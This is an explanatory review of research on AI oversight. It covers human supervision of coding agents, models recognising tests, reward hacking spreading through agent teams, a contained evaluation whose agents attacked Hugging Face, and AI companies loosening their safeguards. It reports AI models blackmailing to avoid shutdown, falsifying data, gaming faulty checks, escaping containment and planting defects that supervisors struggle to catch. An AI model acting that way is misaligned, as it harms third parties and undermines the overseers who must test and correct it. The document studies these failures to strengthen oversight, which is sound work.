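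Many studies also measured the wrong thing for oversight. The most common measure in the review was the accuracy of the final decision. Suppose an AI adviser is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who approves everything scores 95% but catches no errors. A reviewer who catches half the errors but wrongly rejects 4% of the good advice scores about 94%, yet is much more useful if the errors are dangerous. Newer studies avoid this problem by having people decide before they see the AI's advice, then counting how often they stick to a right answer when the advice is wrong.

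Trials involving AI also go out of date unusually fast. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run randomised trials of how much AI helps people with tasks such as biology and hacking. Companies can change a model mid-trial without telling anyone. One interviewee preparing a study of cyberattacks noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept. Control group members, who are supposed to work without AI, can open a chatbot on their phones. When a new model comes out, researchers can't simply rerun the trial as they would a computer benchmark, because they need new participants, who by then have more experience with AI.

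These trials measured how much AI helped its users, not how well people supervised it, but most of the same difficulties apply to trials of supervision. If next year's coding agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, its supervisors will have fewer visible failures to keep them alert, and they may miss more of the hidden ones. They may also have better tools for checking its work. We can't tell from a trial of this year's agent which effect will be larger.

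Practitioners also told Paskov and colleagues that they cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals instead. Oversight researchers have an advantage because the attacker they worry about is an AI system, which they can train. But they still have to guess what a future system could do.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. For new causal claims, it also recommends a p-value below 0.005 rather than the usual 0.05. The finding that tricks sway human judges meets that standard (p = 0.002). The improvement that Carro and colleagues found from debate (p = 0.028) and the apparent effect of a visible failure on programmers (p = 0.046) do not. Debate may still be useful, particularly as two research groups have now found that it helps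 people with mistaken beliefs. But the evidence that debaters can manipulate human judges is at least as strong as the evidence that debate helps those judges.

### Supervising a system that is trying to get away with something

The experiments give fairly good evidence that people miss a lot even when they are paying attention, often without knowing it, and that skill, feedback and an opposing argument can all help. It is less clear whether these would still help against a capable and persistent deceiver.

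Formal guarantees for debate are less reassuring than they seem because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, they treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. The paper's own guarantees depend instead on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. In the coding experiment, people misread 5 of the 35 pieces of evidence that exposed a defect (14%), which gives a rough estimate of something close to the second rate. But researchers chose those defects, and a deceptive system could choose ones whose symptoms are easy to misread.

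Even quite poor supervision could be a serious obstacle to an AI system that has to deceive people many times. Participants fixed 39% of hidden defects overall. If that rate held for each of ten defects independently, all ten would get past a supervisor less than 1% of the time, and finding one deliberate defect might be enough for the supervisor to stop trusting the system.

However, the rate ranged from 75% for the function that ignored refunds to 8% for the hardest task. A system that had learned to plant only defects of the hardest kind would get all ten past the supervisor about 43% of the time. It could learn which defects are hardest to catch by watching what its supervisors fix, and it could wait for a long run of correct work before trying. None of the agents in these experiments could do either, because the researchers decided in advance where every defect would go.

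Catching the defect may not be enough either. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that some oversight arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The programmers in the coding experiment could fix whatever they found, but an employee who finds a defect the day before a major release may have to persuade a manager to delay the release.

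## Whether AI systems act in tests as they do in use

The programmers who supervised coding agents knew they were in an experiment, and one of them began to expect a trap. An AI model can also come to suspect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. The model might deliberately behave well until it wins approval, but it might also have no such plan and simply have learned to be more careful when a situation looks artificial.

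### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reports to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that remarked during a retrieval task in 2024 that some text might be there "to test if I was paying attention". *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, a year later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

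The simplest way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working out an answer, and count the runs in which it mentions a possible test. Another AI model can do the reading, following written rules. Under the rules in *Value Leakage* (2026), even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" counts, and stricter rules would give a lower figure. This method misses anything the model doesn't write down. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of runs, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested.

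Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead train a simple detector to pick out the patterns of activity that distinguish tests from real use. Outsiders seldom have that access, so Li and colleagues ask the model. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each record and answers up to five questions about it, for example whether the exchange seems intended for a real purpose or for assessment. The record's score is

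score = answers pointing to a test ÷ questions asked

They then calculate the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results for twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

The scores depend on which questions and conversations a study uses. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model understated another model's ability by up to 0.08. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a study could make a model seem better or worse at telling tests from real use by changing whose conversations represent real use. Nobody has checked the method's assumption that models answer honestly, and a model that concealed its ability would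 get a low score.

A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was, or might be, in a test in 50.6% of samples. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models seem to be moving in the same direction. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reported that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested but didn't always put it into words.

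### How suspicion could distort a result

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. As Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recount in *Teaching Claude Why*, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One Claude model resorted to blackmail far more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said the scenario was a test.

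The study can't establish that the model behaved well because it had noticed the test, since nobody assigned the model's beliefs at random. In a run already heading towards refusal, the model might have mentioned the test as one more reason to refuse. In a run heading towards blackmail, it might have stressed how real and urgent everything was. Or some accident of wording early in a run might have affected both what the model said about the scenario and what it did. By contrast, Olken randomly chose which Indonesian villages to warn of an audit, so he could conclude that expecting one reduced theft.

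The equivalent for a model is to change its awareness of being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is much better evidence that awareness matters, although altering that activity may also change other things.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

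Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

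A little algebra shows how large the distortion could be. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, b how often it misbehaves in those runs, and u how often it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. The testers see

observed rate = s × b + (1 − s) × u

In ordinary use, where the model is presumably rarely suspicious that it is being tested, its rate of misbehavior will be close to u, the rate when it is not suspicious. If the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, b is zero, and u equals the rate observed in tests divided by (1 − s), where s is the share of test cases in which the model is suspicious.

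In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Suppose it never did so when it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in half the runs, the rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, which is still low. If it suspected a test in 99% of runs but usually didn't say so, the rate in the remaining 1% would be 17%. Both figures assume that the unsuspecting runs otherwise resemble real use. A high rate of stated suspicion is therefore a smaller problem than uncertainty about how often Astra suspects a test without saying so. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

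Developers can reduce the problem by building tests out of real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra finish it while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the original from the simulation picked the simulation 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but several models had done that work.

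A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop in flagged tasks was about as large where neither model mentioned a test, which suggests that stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain it. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Some of the drop might therefore reflect less disclosure rather than less misbehaviour.

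### Raising the score without fixing the fault

Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in test scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

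Training on cases like the test made the problem look almost solved on the test itself, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits covering a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much safer in general.

Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked better. These conversations are quite unlike the test, in which the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it, but training on them matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without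 this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Good behaviour can therefore spread beyond the cases used in training, and a developer can check whether it has by keeping some tests separate from training. But the audits were also artificial, and the company that trained the model ran them. They show that the advice carried over from one kind of test to another, which is encouraging, but they don't show how the model behaves in use.

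Small details of a test can also change how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Both models in the experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published its blackmail study, so that training couldn't have included text about it. Later models may well have been trained on such text, and may therefore recognise the scenario.

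A model might also take account of the training process itself. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasoned during training about grading, rewards or monitoring, and that this became slightly more common as training went on, though the trend varied between datasets. This reasoning doesn't necessarily affect what a model does. If it did, a model could behave well in training because it expected a reward, and that behavior would be poor evidence of how it would act when nobody was grading it.

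### From one agent to many

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one automatic check was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular checks, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code aimed at the faulty check in order to pass it.

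Vaid found that 7% of agents running on a model called GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's earlier submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% among those who saw only honest work.

Some of the difference in cheating between lone agents and teams came from their instructions rather than the presence of other agents. In the first round, when there was nothing to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible checks would be accepted. Lone agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A trial of lone agents would have given much better warning if it had used the team's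 instructions.

Seeing accepted cheats still had a large effect of its own on several models. In an experiment that changed only how many of the submissions on view were accepted cheats, these were the shares of agents that cheated:

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

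Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for Claude models in general, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Even the ranking of models may not carry over from one setting to another.

Catching a cheat gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. They may have copied it because it showed them a method that worked. A reviewer with an almost perfect record on individual submissions could still oversee a team in which a third of the members cheat.

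Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more, provided they came early. When agents could see one cheater whose work had not been marked as accepted, 61 of 80 cheated. After one warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

Trials of one group also may not predict how another group will behave. In networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater and no submissions marked as accepted, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

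Teams can also behave less safely when no agent is cheating. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models write a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients used to evaluate the program, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it made no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be

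(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams were more willing than single agents to sacrifice patients' welfare. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a developer couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from a single agent's, or from how a team using the same model behaved on another task.

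Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts of the program, so teams were less likely to test the finished version on real data, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the estimated gap from 24 points to 4, averaged over the models. The adjustment is statistical and relies on another AI model's reading of the transcripts, and it worked much less well for the news recommender.

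Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program worked better, especially when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start. The safety lead could change any file, so it had a power to act that some human overseers lack. The combination helped on the programming tasks, and a slightly different version helped when teams wrote consulting proposals. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, but their result suggests that some group failures can be repaired with little effort once somebody has tested the group.

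### Faults that appear even in recognised tests

Models also misbehave in tests that they recognise, so testers still find faults. A model can recognise a test without knowing what the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works out that it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier, forbidden way to get the answer. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, even though its reasoning included remarks about how the trap was constructed. Astra never made such an attack. OpenAI hadn't built training exercises to imitate this test, so Astra's result is some evidence that it had learned something more general. But Astra also reasoned a good deal about how the test worked, mostly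 about whether the problems were deliberately impossible, which makes its result harder to interpret than Sol's.

Kaur's example can show why. The test detects 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, so finding a fault raises the odds that a system is unsafe ninefold, and a clean result lowers them ninefold. If unsafe systems recognise the test half the time and behave perfectly when they do, it detects only 45% of them. A fault then still raises the odds 4.5-fold (45 ÷ 10), but a clean result lowers them only about 1.6-fold (90 ÷ 55). Evaluation awareness of this kind leaves the test fairly good at finding faults but makes it much worse at ruling them out.

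The reply has a limit, because a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is fake would fail tests but cause no trouble in use. It isn't safe to assume that a model is of this kind, since a test can have real victims. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be contained broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their finding that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days.

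Knowing they were being evaluated did not keep the agents within the evaluation's limits, because they were trying to get past it. The incident is weaker evidence that agents corrupt one another, since Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that those that joined in had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. But the incident shows that a trial of a capable AI system is low-stakes only while containment holds. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

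## AI companies and regulators when their safeguards became costly

The Hugging Face break-in gave AI companies more to lose by keeping some of their earlier promises. In a quiet year, a company that admits outside evaluators gives up little more than staff time. After the company's agents have attacked another business, the same evaluators may publish findings that lead to lawsuits or new laws. Researchers can't randomly assign crises to companies, but they can study safeguards that companies adopted when little was at stake and see whether those safeguards lasted once the stakes rose.

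### A board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it added a profit-making arm in 2019, the non-profit's board stayed in charge. The board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. This arrangement burdened investors and staff very little while the board left that power unused.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

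Altman's dismissal is a poor test of whether a board could stop an unsafe release. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about safety. It concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board may have lost its authority because it threatened something valuable, because it gave the staff almost no reasons, or because its decision was wrong. A better-prepared board might have kept more support. The episode is better evidence that a board needs employees and investors who will tolerate its decisions, which nobody could have learned from the quiet years before the dismissal.

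OpenAI restructured in 2025, and the non-profit still controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, nine of the non-profit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. An agreement with California's attorney general required OpenAI to add, within a year, one more non-profit director who was not on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who devised the low-stakes bound described earlier. The critics say this met the minimum requirement but not its intent. OpenAI complied with a rule that an outsider could enforce, but this rule was easy to follow.

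### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it also committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

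From the start, Anthropic's commitment allowed it to loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cases where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic introduced its first set of stricter safeguards in May 2025 and later described their cost to the company as reasonable (Anthropic, 2026). The next levels of safeguards looked much harder to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, including protection against state-level theft of model weights, to a list of recommendations for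 the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

Anthropic mainly argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It had also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

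In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now expect it to make an effort on safety only where this doesn't interfere much with business. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The remark is equally consistent with concern about global safety and concern about losing customers.

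The two explanations lead to different predictions about what Anthropic will do next. If it acted for safety, it should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone and restore the stronger safeguards once its rivals adopt them. Its new policy includes commitments to restore the safeguards on that condition, but Williams and Freund think it has campaigned less than it should by its own reasoning.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a risk report is required only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

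Anthropic changed its rule on pausing before the rule could force a large sacrifice, so nobody found out whether it would have paused. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The company's record before the change was good evidence that it would make moderate sacrifices for safety, but weak evidence that it would make enormous ones. Budish's model of the selfish contractor predicts something similar, although a contractor who cheats does so secretly and Anthropic announced its change.

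### Three dismissals and a smaller pilot

On 12 September 2026, after METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. About three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

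In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety committees that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the work was going on. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put this in writing. Balesni says it accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

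OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its information policies (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

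OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished the researchers for helping METR or enforced confidentiality rules that it would have enforced anyway. The rules may also have been so unclear that each side sincerely believes its own account. Any of these explanations could have much the same effect on other employees. If they don't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, they will probably have fewer of them, and the evaluator will learn less than it did in the summer.

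The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict evaluators' access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, still named METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. But the access was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

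Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce staff six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include its most capable ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working inside the company for four months.

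These terms give OpenAI some of the influence over its assessors that factories in Gujarat had over their auditors before the trial. But they also include protections those auditors lacked. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests for access the company refused, and will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the non-profit's board. Apollo may explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

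Nobody has shown that the dismissals led to the narrower access. Another possible reason is fear of exposing trade secrets, which applies beyond OpenAI. Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

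### How far a few cases go

These disputes involve only two companies, and they are well known because something dramatic happened. When a company keeps a safeguard despite the expense, it seldom makes the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often safeguards fail. They also lack a comparison group. We don't know what OpenAI would have offered evaluators if it had kept the three researchers, or what Anthropic would have done if its rivals had moved more slowly. Much of the evidence comes from people defending their own conduct.

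No one has measured the pressure in each case. OpenAI's board faced the possible loss of nearly the whole staff within days, while Anthropic faced a disadvantage it expected in the future. Knowing that both gave way would be more useful if we also knew how much pressure each could have withstood.

### Asking the public to write the rules

AI companies have also invited the public to help decide how their models behave. Landemore cites one such project, Collective Constitutional AI (2023), in support of a global assembly. Members of the public proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting principles matched Anthropic's own. The participants put more emphasis than Anthropic did on objectivity and on making the system accessible to people with disabilities.

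Anthropic did not have to use these principles in its products, but in 2024 it added one of them, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said the results would not be binding, at least for the time being. The teams produced prototypes, and OpenAI then set up an internal group to work on public input. In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people on its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules where respondents disagreed with it.

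The public influenced both companies' rules, though the companies chose which suggestions to accept. Neither company asked participants to decide something that could cost it a great deal of money, such as whether to delay a model, so we can't tell from the trials whether a company would obey an expensive decision.

Andrew Hall, who runs the Free Systems lab, raised a related objection in January 2026, soon after Anthropic published a much revised constitution for Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* reprints part of his essay. Hall credits Anthropic with thinking about the problem in public, but he argues that the document is "enlightened absolutism, written down" and not really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at any time.

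Anthropic could reply that the constitution's purpose is to shape Claude's behaviour. Hall himself separates the danger of an AI system seizing power from the danger of a company or government using AI to do so, and he thinks the constitution is aimed at the first. It could succeed at that without restraining Anthropic at all. But his objection is serious for anyone who treats the constitution as a check on the company. A month after he made it, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause without needing the agreement of any court or regulator. The company had issued three more versions of its scaling policy by the end of May.

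### A safety case with an assumption about people

Outsiders with no power over a company can still examine its reasoning if the company publishes it. Google DeepMind published its reasoning about Gemini 2.5 Pro in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

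According to the safety case, a scheming model would need some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. The stealth requirement rested on the assumption that employees under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do.

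*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found little support for that premise. DeepMind had listed threat modelling and examples as its evidence, but the six reviewers found only a short paragraph stating that oversight had worked in the past. The safety case also didn't specify what the oversight involved in practice. Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems work faster than employees, may all make the same mistake at once and can produce more output than people can check.

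The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases also involved mistakes rather than sabotage, but ordinary checks that let an accidental fault through might let a deliberate one through too.

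Barrett and colleagues also asked whether the test results would carry over to actual use. They judged the stealth tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They judged the situational awareness tests the same way.

The review took about four person-months, and the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't establish whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions, which may be unfair if DeepMind never used it to make one. DeepMind made the criticism possible by publishing an unusually clear argument. If harsh reviews discourage other companies from publishing theirs, outsiders will have less to examine.

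### Sandboxes and what they measured

Regulators also run pilots. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and close supervision. Britain opened the first one for financial technology, and more than 50 countries have since used the idea. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to provide one for AI. Firms in these sandboxes remain liable for harm to other people but avoid administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith.

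The best-known evidence comes from Britain, where Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the financial sandbox, relative to firms that didn't enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They may have benefited because the regulator reduced legal uncertainty, or because investors took admission as a sign of quality.

This is good evidence that sandboxes help young firms raise money, but it doesn't establish that customers were safer. Investors might even be relying on an endorsement the product hasn't earned. Critics call it "risk-washing" when a superficial assessment makes a product look less risky than it is.

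A sandbox could also make regulators too optimistic about how firms will behave later. The firms have volunteered, the regulator has chosen them, and its staff watch a few products closely. A firm that reports a fault gets advice instead of a fine. Once that firm has millions of customers and faces a penalty for the same fault, it has much more reason to keep quiet. A sandbox can still teach a regulator how a technology works, which would help it notice when a firm is hiding something.

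### Pilots that acquire defenders

Regulators may find it hard to end a trial, whatever they learn from it. The economist Scott Wallsten argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* that a policy experiment creates interest groups faster than it creates evidence. Firms invest under the new rules within months, while useful data may take years. By then the debate is more about who would lose if the policy ended than about whether it worked.

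His main example is a band of American radio spectrum that the military shares with commercial users. Federal users have priority, followed by companies that bought licences at auction, and anyone else can use what is left. Cable and mobile phone companies wanted different rules, and calling the scheme an experiment helped the FCC go ahead despite the disagreement. One commissioner called the scheme "one big experiment" that the FCC could alter if it didn't work well.

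In 2018 the FCC made the licences cover larger areas and last longer. Wallsten attributes this to bargaining between the groups the scheme had created, not to anything the experiment revealed. After more than a decade, people know that the sharing technology works and that it hardly interferes with military users. Yet at a panel in February 2026, the two sides still couldn't agree on how to measure success, and firms that had invested under the existing rules were warning the FCC not to change them.

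Wallsten acknowledges that some pilots end. Texas closed a trial of combined health coverage in December 2025 and moved its members to other plans. The US patent office let a pilot with few defenders lapse in 2024, after extending it repeatedly since 2013. He chose the spectrum case because it illustrates his argument unusually clearly, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

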